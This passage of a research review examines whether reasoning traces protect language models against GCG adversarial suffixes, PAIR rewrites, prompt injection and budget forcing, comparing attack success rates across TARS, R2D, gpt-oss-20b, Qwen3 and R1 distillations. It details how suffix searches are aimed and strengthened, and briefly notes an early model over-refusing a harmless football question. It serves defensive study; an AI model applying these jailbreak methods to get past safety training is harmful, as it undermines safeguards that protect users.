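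Both models are small and inexpensive. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because attacks in their trial runs almost never succeeded, which they attribute to the companies' extensive safety mechanisms. These mechanisms can include filters and account-level restrictions as well as the model's training, so a near-zero success rate wouldn't show how much reasoning contributed to the models' resistance.

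Some researchers still test new attacks on old closed models, as Rajput and Subramanyam did with their suffix generator in November 2026. The newest model in these transfer studies that was clearly reasoning is GPT-5, from 2025, which Hofer and colleagues tested only for prompt injection.

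## Suffixes optimized on small models trained to reason about safety

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Taeyoun Kim and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran GCG directly on several versions of one small model, including one that answers without reasoning. This is a closer comparison than any in the transfer experiments. By their measure, the model trained with their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), responded safely to about 90% of GCG attacks.

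### One small model, trained four ways

Every version began as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model that doesn't produce a reasoning trace. For TARS, the team first fine-tuned it on about 3,600 traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 1,000 harmful requests. They kept this training light so that the model would learn the format without settling on one way of reasoning, and they didn't require the traces to be safe. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,000 requests, a mix of harmful ones, harmless ones, and ambiguous ones that sounded harmful but weren't.

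The reward for each response was

$$R = F \times \begin{cases} S & \text{for a harmful request,} \\ H & \text{for a harmless or ambiguous one.} \end{cases}$$

*F* is 1 if the response contains both trace markers in the right order and 0 otherwise. *S* depends on *m*, the highest harmfulness rating that an automatic moderation tool gives the answer. It is 1 when *m* is below 0.1 and 1 − *m* otherwise. *H* measures how well the answer does what the user asked. The safety score doesn't cover the trace, so this training doesn't penalize harmful text there.

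The harmless requests keep the model from learning to refuse everything. An early version trained only on harmful requests cut its reasoning short and refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

The team trained three other versions for comparison, using the same requests and a similar amount of computation. One was fine-tuned further on R1's traces. Another was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. The last was trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward models but without any traces, so it answers directly.

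### Where the search aimed

For the reasoning models, the team optimized suffixes with GCG to make the trace start with a compliant opening, because it considered searching through the full trace infeasible. However, the TARS model's traces averaged only 290 to 457 tokens across four groups of requests from another benchmark. With 400-token traces, a search that generates one new trace per candidate would take about five GPU-hours per suffix at the industry benchmark speeds cited earlier. That is practical for a handful of requests, but not for all 400 HarmBench behaviors the team tested.

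### Three abnormal outputs

GCG sometimes disrupted the format of the TARS model's output. The team describes three patterns:

- The model writes a harmful answer where the trace should be, closes it, and then gives a safe final answer. In one example, a user asks how to disable the GPS tracker on a rental scooter. The trace is an eight-step guide, and the answer after it is a refusal.
- The output opens by agreeing to help but turns into a refusal in the same sentence. The end-of-thinking marker never appears.
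- The model begins an ordinary trace and never closes it. The team calls this unfinished reasoning, but the model in their example does reach a decision. It recognizes a request for a death threat, refuses inside the trace and stops.

In the first two patterns, the search produced the compliant opening and the model still refused, which is good evidence that the model can recover. In the third, the opening never appeared, so the search may have been too weak. All three examples are failed attacks, so they don't show what went wrong when an attack succeeded.

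### How often the attack worked

The team reports the defense success rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate. They compared a TARS model and an imitation model, both trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, with ambiguous ones counted as harmless. A response counts as closed if it contains the end-of-thinking marker.

| Under GCG | TARS | Imitation of R1's traces |
|---|---|---|
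| Responses that closed the trace | 68.65% | 91.85% |
| Defense success, trace closed | 92.79% | 82.73% |
| Defense success, trace not closed | 83.82% | 78.90% |

The paper doesn't name the attack for the last row, but it is almost certainly GCG. The figures appear in a discussion of the three abnormal patterns, and the only other candidate is PAIR, an attack that uses readable text. PAIR left just 0.11% of TARS traces open, too few to produce a rate like 83.82%.

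Weighting each rate by its share of responses gives the overall defense success:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{TARS:}\quad & 0.6865 \times 92.79\% + 0.3135 \times 83.82\% \approx 90.0\% \\ \text{Imitation:}\quad & 0.9185 \times 82.73\% + 0.0815 \times 78.90\% \approx 82.4\% \end{aligned}$$

GCG therefore succeeded about 10% of the time on TARS and 18% on the imitation model. If each figure is based on roughly 400 responses, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

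About half of the successes on TARS came from the 31% of responses that never closed the trace. On the imitation model, nine in ten came from responses in the normal format. If a service showed users only the text after the marker, an attacker would get nothing from an unclosed trace, and GCG's success rate would be about 5% on TARS and 16% on the imitation model.

GCG disrupted the format much more often on the safer model, perhaps partly because the TARS model refuses early. In both examples without a marker, it had already declined the request, and most of the unclosed responses were safe. The study has no random-suffix control, so some of the disruption could come from gibberish in general rather than from GCG's search.

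### Why GCG and PAIR rank the models differently

Compared with the model trained with reinforcement learning but no reasoning trace, the imitation model was safer against GCG and less safe against PAIR. TARS, which combines reinforcement learning with a reasoning trace, did best against both attacks.

The difference probably arises because GCG's target opening is the start of the answer on the model without a trace, but the start of the trace on a reasoning model, which can still refuse when it writes its answer. The imitation model also has this second chance to refuse, despite its weaker safety training.

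PAIR, which doesn't depend on the opening, uses another language model to rewrite the request over several rounds, guided by a judge's assessment of the final answer. Kim and colleagues showed the judge and the attacking model only the answer, so a rewrite had to get past both the trace and the answer to score well. The imitation model no longer benefited from where the attack was aimed, and its defense success fell to 72.97% when it closed the trace, compared with 94.45% for TARS. Throughout the study, the team found that imitation generalized poorly to requests unlike those in training.

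*STAIR* (2025), which proposes a different way to train models to reason about safety, found a similar weakness. It fine-tuned a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters on safe reasoning traces. On StrongREJECT, where 1 is the safest score, the model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.98 on plain requests but only from 0.30 to 0.58 under the PAIR attack. The paper lists the lack of reinforcement learning as one possible reason.

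The result may also depend on the model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained chat models on traces from larger reasoning models and attacked them with PAIR. PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 68% on Llama-3.2-1B and from 68% to 18% on Qwen2.5-7B. Imitation alone can therefore help a good deal against readable attacks, at least on some models. For many of the requests that produced an unsafe response, more than half of eight sampled responses were safe. This inconsistency makes a model easier to break for an attacker who can retry. Neither this study nor *STAIR* reports results for GCG.

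### How much of the protection comes from the trace

Because of this difference in what GCG targets, the comparison with the direct-answer model also somewhat favors reasoning. Some of TARS's advantage under GCG could disappear against an attack designed to influence the answer through the trace.

Some of the benefit may also arise before the model writes any reasoning. The team compared the models' internal representations of GCG prompts with those of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, using representations from the prompt alone. The two groups were farther apart in TARS than in the direct-answer model. The team suggests that learning to reason helpfully changes how the model processes a request from the start. This explanation is tentative because they measured the separation after compressing the representations to two dimensions, which can distort distances.

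Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GCG could be stronger against TARS with more computation or a better target string, such as one that reads like the beginning of a reasoning trace leading to a harmful answer. They didn't test either change. The target they used would be out of place in a normal trace, which may have made it easier for the model to change course. They expect stronger attacks to hurt the other models too. That seems likely for extra computation, but a target that imitates reasoning has no obvious equivalent for a model that doesn't reason. In June 2026, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* still described the interaction between jailbreaks and reasoning models as an open research direction.

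### Training a model to assess each request

At least two other studies trained models to reason about safety and tested them with GCG. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, taught chat models to begin every reply by briefly summarizing what the user wants and deciding whether it falls into any of eight harmful categories. The model then answers or refuses. The training data included ordinary harmless requests and nearly 5,000 harmful ones, which GPT-4o-mini had reworded with slang, role play and persuasive arguments.

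The team also retrained the models with one part of the method missing, which makes it possible to see what the written assessment contributes. These are GCG's success rates:

| Version | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89% | 45% |
| Trained without the assessment | 88% | 0% |
| Trained without reworded requests | 50% | 8% |
| Full method | 38% | 0% |

The figures for the original models come from an earlier paper, so small differences from them mean little. On Mistral, GCG succeeded 88% of the time without the assessment and 38% with it. On Llama, training without the assessment already stopped every attack, so any added benefit from reasoning can't be measured.

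Yang and colleagues used HarmBench's implementation of GCG, apparently without adapting it to the assessment at the start of the reply, so the attack probably targeted much the same place as in the TARS study. The 38% on Mistral shows that such an attack can still work fairly often. Most of the failures involved misinformation or illicit and violent activity, and the team suspects that Mistral reasons less well in those areas.

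Other defenses did better against GCG on Mistral. According to the same earlier paper, GCG succeeded 8% of the time on an adversarially trained version and 11% on a version with circuit breaking. PAIR, however, succeeded 60% of the time on the adversarially trained version and never on the version that writes an assessment. The assessment-writing version was therefore weaker against GCG than against PAIR, the opposite of TARS's imitation model. The two studies used different models, training requests and judges, so they don't support a general rule about which kind of attack reasoning defends against better.

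A low attack success rate can be misleading. When the team left the harmless requests out of training, GCG never succeeded on either model, but both models also scored zero on tests of math and general knowledge because they had learned to refuse almost everything.

### Labeling each step of the trace

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-to-Defend*, trained six chat models on traces from a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Their method, R2D, also teaches the model to end each reasoning step with a label that marks it as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. If *t*<sup>+</sup> is the correct label and *t*<sup>−</sup> the opposite one, the added loss is

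$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\log p(t^{+}) - \log p(t^{-})\big)\Big],$$

where *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the correct label. In use, the system hides any reasoning or answer that carries the unsafe label, so R2D also works partly as an output filter.

GCG succeeded on 28% to 90% of the 100 JailbreakBench requests before training and on 0% to 5% afterward. For four of the models, the study also has results with the labels removed and for a separate defense that filters out improbable text:

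| Model | No defense | Traces without labels | Full R2D | Filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 20% | 0% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 53% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Training on traces alone helped every model, though it helped Vicuna only a little. The labels accounted for most of the remaining improvement on Vicuna and Qwen. R2D also did better than the model that supplied the traces, on which the same attack succeeded 17% of the time.

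These low rates are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because Zhu and colleagues transferred the suffixes from elsewhere instead of running the search on the trained models. The filter did about as well without any reasoning, which suggests these particular suffixes were easy to stop. The study also lacks a comparison model trained on the same harmful requests with plain refusals. That kind of training was enough to protect Llama in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and without the comparison, there is no way to separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of extra safety training.

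## Suffixes optimized on released open-weight reasoning models

Few researchers have published suffix searches on reasoning models that companies released for general use. In the best-documented case, Tan and colleagues ran GCG on gpt-oss-20b and got harmful responses to 4.0% of AdvBench requests. The same attack succeeded about ten times as often on a small chatbot that writes no reasoning trace. The models also differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

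### GCG on gpt-oss-20b

Tan and colleagues ran each search for 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, and repeated each attack ten times with different random seeds. GPT-4o judged the responses. Besides AdvBench, they used 100 requests for harmful scripts; GPT-4o wrote these requests from a single example. The table shows average success rates and their standard deviations.

| Model | Writes a trace | AdvBench | Coding requests |
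|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | No | 62.6% ± 3.5 | 66.1% ± 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 39.9% ± 3.2 | 63.4% ± 3.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | 4.0% ± 2.0 | 12.3% ± 4.2 |

An attacker who kept the best of the ten runs for each request could do better than these averages. On gpt-oss-20b, the ten runs together would break 4% of AdvBench requests if they all succeeded on the same ones, and 40% if each succeeded on different ones. For coding requests, the possible range is 12% to 100%. The paper doesn't report where the actual totals fall within these ranges.

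It also leaves out details that matter for a reasoning model. Tan and colleagues don't specify whether the target string was at the start of the trace or the answer, which of the model's three reasoning settings they used, or whether GPT-4o read the trace. They also don't report how likely the target string became, so the low success rate could mean that the model recovered from a manipulated opening or that the search never produced one.

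### Whether size explains the low rate

Tan and colleagues attribute the low rate to gpt-oss-20b's size. They argue that a larger model has a more complicated loss landscape, which makes it harder for the search to find a suffix with a low loss. But gpt-oss-20b also comes from a different company than the two small models, had different safety training, and reasons before it answers, and any of these differences could contribute to the low rate.

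Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, provide a better test of the effect of size because they attacked three sizes of the same chatbot, Qwen2.5-Instruct. They ran GCG for ten steps with 128 candidates per step on 200 HarmBench requests. An attack succeeded if Llama-3.1-8B judged the response at any step unsafe. The success rate was 99% at 0.5 billion parameters, 81% at 3 billion and 73% at 7 billion.

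The computation needed to break half the requests rose about 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that increase is probably because the largest model is 15 times the size, so each step takes more arithmetic. The number of steps may have grown only a little. Larger models do seem to resist GCG better, but a drop from 99% to 73% is much smaller than the one Tan and colleagues found.

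Training made at least as much difference in the same study. Tulu 3's developers published a model from each of three training stages, all with 8 billion parameters. GCG succeeded on 31% of requests after the model had learned from example replies, 52% after it had also learned from preferences between replies, and 54% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

The results for Qwen3 are even harder to explain by model size. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests to Qwen3-4B, about half the rate for the larger Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded more often, on 67% of requests, against a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the extra training used attacks written in natural language, which left the model unprepared for gibberish. Responses averaged only about 180 to 320 tokens, so these tests probably involved little reasoning.

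Other kinds of training can make the search harder. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that GCG needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-picked starting suffix after a model had been fine-tuned and adversarially trained. According to *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment. This method teaches a model to reason explicitly about safety policies before it answers. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to this training as to the model's size or the fact that it produces a reasoning trace.

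### What a stronger search could find

The search was also small, testing about 8% as many candidates as GCG's original set-up, which later studies such as *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) still treat as the default. It was enough to jailbreak the two small models on many requests. But if larger models need more steps, giving every model the same number makes the larger ones look more robust than they are.

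In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues tested suffixes on an open-weight model related to gpt-oss-20b that reasons about safety. The best existing search algorithm succeeded on about 48% of 40 held-out requests, while one designed by an AI agent succeeded on 80%. Testing with only the older algorithms would therefore have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability. These rates don't carry over to gpt-oss-20b, because the tested model labels messages as safe or unsafe instead of answering them.

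There is also direct evidence that 4.0% is not the limit for gpt-oss-20b. Chen and colleagues optimized suffixes on the same model with a different method and report success rates of 67% to 75% on five benchmarks. They graded only final answers, and each rate is an average over four judges, one of which checks for refusal phrases. Harm scores averaged only 0.23 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the successes probably gave an attacker little useful help.

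Results for Qwen3-8B show how much search quality can vary. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) used GCG to look for universal suffixes, and one version of the search succeeded on only one of 100 AdvBench requests. The loss stayed unusually high in that run, so they suspect the optimization failed. Nguyen and colleagues' GCG attack on the same model had a 28% success rate, as scored by a language-model judge, though they optimized a separate suffix for each request.

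### Whether coding requests exploit reasoning

Tan and colleagues also claim that reasoning itself can be exploited, because GCG worked three times as often on coding requests as on AdvBench. They think the model is worse at detecting harm in its own responses when the request is for code.

But Llama-3.2-1B writes no trace, and its success rate was 23.5 percentage points higher on coding requests, compared with 8.3 points for gpt-oss-20b. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the claim, since a rate that starts at 4.0% can triple and still be low. Comparing the odds (successes per failure) is fairer. The odds were 3.4 times as high for coding requests on gpt-oss-20b and 2.6 times as high on Llama-3.2-1B. Given the large standard deviations, these ratios are not clearly different. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the rates for the two kinds of request differed by less than the margin of error.

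A simpler explanation is that models are more likely to answer the coding requests, or that the responses are more likely to be judged harmful. A script that deletes logs or scans for weaknesses can have legitimate uses, so a model has less reason to refuse it. GPT-4o also wrote the coding requests and judged the responses, and its instructions didn't require the code to work. One published example of a successful attack begins with generic functions and placeholder login details.

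The word "reasoning" causes some of the confusion, because Tan and colleagues call coding a reasoning-intensive task on all three models, whether or not the model writes a trace. Their examples show harmful answers from gpt-oss-20b but no traces in which it mistakes a harmful coding request for a harmless one. Such traces would support their explanation, as would a larger gap between the two kinds of request when the same model reasons than when it doesn't.

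### Distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models with weaker safety training can be much easier to attack than gpt-oss-20b. *The Cost of Thinking* (Fan Yang, 2025) tested GCG on two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and on ordinary chatbots of similar size, using requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. A response counted as harmful only if three commercial language models all judged it harmful.

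| Model | Writes a trace | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 86.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | No | 3.1% | 50.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 39.0% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | No | 0.2% | 1.0% |

These results don't show that reasoning makes a model easier to attack. The distilled models always reason, so Yang had to compare them with different models, which had their own safety training. The study also has no results for requests without a suffix. Jiang and colleagues found that R1's distilled versions often gave unsafe answers to plain requests, so GCG may have caused only some of the successes. Still, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 39.0% shows that writing a trace doesn't reliably stop GCG.

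A limited search found no published white-box suffix attack on QwQ-32B's refusals. The full DeepSeek-R1 also appears to be untested in this way, and it would need far more hardware than the models in these experiments.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Qwen3 models allow a much closer comparison because users can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Yang ran GCG on four model sizes in both modes. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same four sizes on harmful requests without a suffix. In the table, the first figure is with reasoning off and the second is with reasoning on.

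| Model | GCG on AdvBench | GCG on HarmBench | Other requests, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 73.3% → 90.2% | 79.5% → 88.0% | 47.1% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.6% → 33.3% | 26.0% → 47.5% | 31.7% → 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0% → 6.2% | 18.5% → 25.5% | 16.4% → 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.8% → 9.2% | 13.0% → 26.0% | 18.3% → 20.0% |

GCG succeeded more often with reasoning on at every model size and on both benchmarks. One would expect the opposite if the reasoning trace gave the model a useful chance to reconsider. Yang also reused successful attacks from the open models on two commercial models with a reasoning switch, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash. Turning reasoning on raised GCG's success rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 26.7% for Qwen-Plus, but only from 0.0% to 0.8% for Doubao.

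The figures with reasoning off also weaken the case that gpt-oss-20b's size explains its low attack success rate. Qwen3-1.7B had a rate of 5.6% on AdvBench, close to gpt-oss-20b's 4.0%, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters and wasn't reasoning. The two studies used different judges, and Yang doesn't report the search budget, but the Qwen3-1.7B result still shows that a model can have a rate this low without being large or producing a reasoning trace.

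Part of the increase with reasoning on may come from how Yang graded responses. The judges' instructions include an example in which the graded text contains a full reasoning trace. If the judges also saw traces in the experiment, they could have counted a response with harmful reasoning and a safe answer as a success, which could happen only with reasoning on. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of R1 models, more than a fifth of responses to StrongREJECT requests combined harmful reasoning with a safe answer. An effect of that size could account for most of the differences in Yang's results.

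Latif and colleagues avoided this problem by grading the final answer separately, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. They still found more unsafe answers with reasoning on at all four model sizes. The increases were statistically significant for the three smaller models, including when only requests with a final answer in both modes were counted. So some of the extra risk exists without any attack. The increases with GCG were larger at every size, but subtracting Latif and colleagues' increases from them wouldn't isolate the suffix's effect, because the studies used different requests and judges. With reasoning off, Qwen3-4B gave more unsafe answers to Latif and colleagues' plain requests than to AdvBench requests with a suffix.

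Yang also doesn't say whether each mode had its own search, which greatly affects how to interpret the results. If the suffixes came from a search with reasoning off, the results with reasoning on measure how well those suffixes transfer. If each mode had its own search, the target string may have been at the start of the answer with reasoning off and at the start of the trace with reasoning on.

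The published table may also contain an error. AutoDAN's results on the four Qwen3 models are the same for AdvBench and HarmBench in both modes, except for one figure that differs by 0.1 percentage points. Two different sets of requests would be very unlikely to produce such a match. The GCG results don't have this problem, but they come from the same table.

To explain the increase, Yang searched the harmful responses for phrases associated with refusal or harm and found at least one in about 80% of them. Yang concludes that the models mostly recognized the requests as harmful and answered anyway. That would fit the earlier evidence that a jailbreak can suppress a model's refusal direction while leaving its representation of harmfulness intact. But the list includes common expressions such as "never" and "is not," so many of the matches may not show that a model recognized harm. About a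 third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes, which is more specific evidence that the models came up with a justification for answering.

Results on Qwen3 don't necessarily hold for all reasoning models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares four newer models in both modes on a red-teaming benchmark, with GPT-5 as the judge and no suffix search.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
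|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% | 33.9% |
| A.X K1 | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% | 40.6% |

Reasoning nearly tripled the attack success rate on A.X K2 but cut it by more than a third on GLM-5.1. The report suggests the effect depends on how a model's safety behavior is divided between its reasoning trace and its final answer. Reasoning's effect on suffix attacks may depend on the same division, but no one seems to have tested suffixes on these models with reasoning on and off.

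### The comparison that is still missing

A clean test would search for suffixes separately with reasoning off and with reasoning on, then try both sets in both modes. If the suffixes found with reasoning off fail when reasoning is on, but those found with reasoning on succeed, the trace protects the model only from attacks optimized without it. If both sets fail with reasoning on, even though the search with reasoning on made its target string likely, the model is probably recovering as it reasons. If both sets work better with reasoning on, the trace is probably a weakness.

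The test would also need plain requests and random suffixes in both modes, and a judge that reads only the final answer. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B would be good candidates because researchers have already run GCG on both and can turn their reasoning off. Testing larger models from several families would show whether the result depends on how a developer trained the model, as the differences between A.X K2 and GLM-5.1 suggest it might.

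## Whether longer reasoning weakens a suffix

Reasoning models differ in whether and how long they reason, and many let the user set a reasoning budget. If a reasoning trace gives the model a chance to recover from a suffix, a longer trace should give it more chances. Experiments with other attacks support this when the model has a clear-cut rule to follow, but the support is much weaker when the request is simply harmful. A limited search found no study that varied the reasoning budget while keeping a GCG suffix fixed.

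### Clear rules and ambiguous requests

Zaremba and colleagues got their clearest results on arithmetic. They told o1-preview or o1-mini to ignore everything inside a marked block, then posed a problem. The attacker controlled the text in the block and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. In one attack, the block contained many examples with the attacker's preferred answers. In another, a second language model had up to 25 attempts, using its earlier failures to revise the attack.

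For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, because with very little reasoning the model couldn't work out seven times the answer, which the attack required it to do.

On harmful requests, the effect of more reasoning depended on the attack. The team combined 60 requests from StrongREJECT with 35 existing jailbreaks and scored each model on its worst 10% of responses. Safety improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But when a language model could rewrite the requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The team attributes this to the grading, because the rewrites often removed any sign of bad intent, and the grader counted answers as harmful that might not break OpenAI's rules.

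That explanation wouldn't apply to an adversarial suffix, which leaves the harmful request in plain words. The test with 35 fixed jailbreaks is therefore a closer comparison, and its result is more encouraging.

The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The team collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

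| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per new successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The middle column nearly holds the attack fixed, and most of the decline there occurs by level 3. But each level was tested on a different set of 80 prompts. Level 1 was tested only on prompts that had worked at higher reasoning levels, and level 5 only on prompts that had worked at lower ones. If prompts found at higher levels are stronger, this alone would produce some of the decline.

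Neither the paper's list of attack methods nor its appendix includes an optimized suffix. A reused suffix could still be among the 35 jailbreaks, which came from social media and earlier papers and aren't listed individually. On nearly all tasks, more reasoning also helped against soft tokens, which are optimized input vectors that ordinary users can't enter. But attacks with enough soft tokens still worked well at the highest reasoning levels tested.

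### Forcing open models to reason for longer

OpenAI's paper gives little detail about how the team increased reasoning. Wu and colleagues used budget forcing, which anyone can apply to an open model. If the reasoning trace reaches a set token budget, the software closes it and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the software adds a word that prompts it to continue. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

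One prompt injection test used 500 prompts, each with a main task and a passage of data that contained an unrelated instruction. In one, the model had to interpret a statute, and the passage about it ended with a request to say what books are made of. The prompts told the model not to follow instructions in the data. QwQ-32B ignored the extra instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. With more reasoning, it also withheld a secret in its instructions more often, with the rate rising from around 60% to 80%.

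For harmful requests, the team used 450 prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model refused. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget, and the other models' refusal rates changed only slightly.

The harmful-request test is more relevant to jailbreak suffixes than the injection test. In the injection test, the rule is in the prompt, so the model can check the extra instruction against it. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the model usually has to rely on what it learned in safety training about which requests to refuse. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help much.

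But these requests had no suffix. Longer reasoning didn't make Qwen3-8B refuse the 30% of requests it normally answers. A suffix matters for the other 70%, which the model normally refuses. Longer reasoning might restore some of the refusals that a suffix removes, even if it has no effect on plain requests.

A model can also spend extra computation on several separate reasoning traces, instead of one long one, and vote on the final answer. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing methods of this kind offer little protection against prompt injection, because an attack pushes all the samples in the same direction. If samples are independent, a majority vote lowers the success rate of an attack that works on fewer than half of them, but raises it for a stronger attack. With five samples, an attack that succeeds on 31% of individual samples wins the vote about 18% of the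 time, while one that succeeds on 60% wins about 68% of the time.

### When the attacker can read the trace

The improvements above were all measured on the model's final output. When Wu and colleagues graded only the traces, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. On the injection test, the resistance of a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

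They explain this with a simple probability argument. A trace that already contains harmful text still contains it after the model writes more, so the risk can't fall as the trace grows. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, then the probability of at least one harmful token in a trace of *L* tokens satisfies

$$P(\text{harmful text}) \ge 1 - (1-p)^L.$$

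If *p*, the minimum chance that each token is harmful, is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful token is at least about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Assuming that this minimum stays constant is a strong assumption, since a model that has firmly decided to refuse may spend the rest of its trace on harmless text. A single harmful token is also far from usable instructions.

Hiding the trace removes most, but not all, of this risk. In a public competition that Wu and colleagues cite, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

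### Why the success rate might level off

A simple model shows how longer reasoning could eliminate one attack and barely affect another. Divide the trace into steps, and let *c<sub>n</sub>* be the share of traces that are heading toward a harmful answer after *n* steps. At each step, a trace heading toward harm turns toward refusal with probability *h*, and one heading toward refusal turns toward harm with probability *k*. Then

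$$c_n = c_\infty + (c_0 - c_\infty)(1-h-k)^n, \qquad c_\infty = \frac{k}{h+k}.$$

Suppose a suffix makes 60% of traces start badly, and the model recovers with a probability of 20% per step.

| Chance per step of turning toward harm | Heading toward harm after 10 steps | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 2% | 13% | 9% |
| 10% | 34% | 33% |

In the first row, longer reasoning eventually defeats the attack. The arithmetic results are similar, since a model that has understood the instruction to ignore the block has little reason to change course. An ambiguous request may be more like the last row, because further reasoning can produce arguments for answering as well as for refusing. In that case, a plain request that starts with only 2% of traces heading toward harm would become riskier with more reasoning, as it approaches the same long-run level.

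The example assumes that the suffix affects only the start of the trace, but the suffix stays in the input and can influence every later step. If it makes recovery less likely throughout, the long-run level will be high, and more reasoning won't remove the suffix's effect. The chance of recovery may also fall as the trace grows. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that, in its jailbreak tests, activity along a refusal-related direction weakened as traces grew longer.

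### Whether the model's training has to come first

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that longer reasoning should help more when the training data resembles the components of the attacked input. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. A safety rule protects a model only if the model can still follow instructions when the input is under attack, and they argue that this ability depends on training.

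Their evidence comes entirely from images. They began with a puzzling result in OpenAI's study, which used 200 photographs altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The alterations worked 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and still worked 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown. One model misperceived a bird as a swimmer, and a model can't correct that kind of mistake by reasoning about swimmers.

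To test the hypothesis, McDonald and colleagues used a 20-billion-parameter vision model built on gpt-oss and made it reason about the same photographs for different numbers of tokens. Longer reasoning barely improved its accuracy. They then used attacked pictures to retrain the part of the model that processes images, and after that longer reasoning helped significantly.

They found a similar pattern in three smaller models trained to different degrees on attacked images. They repeated a protective instruction in the prompt as a crude substitute for reasoning, and counted how many optimization steps a white-box attack needed. With strong alterations, going from no instruction to five copies raised the average from 6.2 to 7.4 steps for the model with no such training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the one with the most. With weaker alterations, which leave an image closer to ordinary training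 data, the model with moderate training benefited too.

Another of their tests is less decisive. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on the altered photographs from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model with no training on attacked images, and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the model with the most such training. Only the second increase was statistically significant at the 1% level the team chose, though the first would have been significant at the more common 5% level. With 200 images, the difference between the two gains may be due to chance.

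For text, the hypothesis predicts that longer reasoning will help most against readable jailbreaks, which resemble ordinary training data, and least against gibberish. It should help more against gibberish if the model has trained on optimized suffixes. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that extra safety training on natural-language attacks left Qwen3-4B more vulnerable to GCG, which fits the role the hypothesis gives to training data, but they didn't vary the amount of reasoning.

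The prediction may not carry over to suffixes, because a suffix leaves the request readable, whereas an altered image can hide what the model needs to recognize. A model could restate the request early in its trace and then reason about familiar text, even if it had never seen a similar suffix. However, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a strong suffix can nearly crowd out the request in the model's attention just before the reply. If this continued throughout the trace, a suffix would act more like an altered image.

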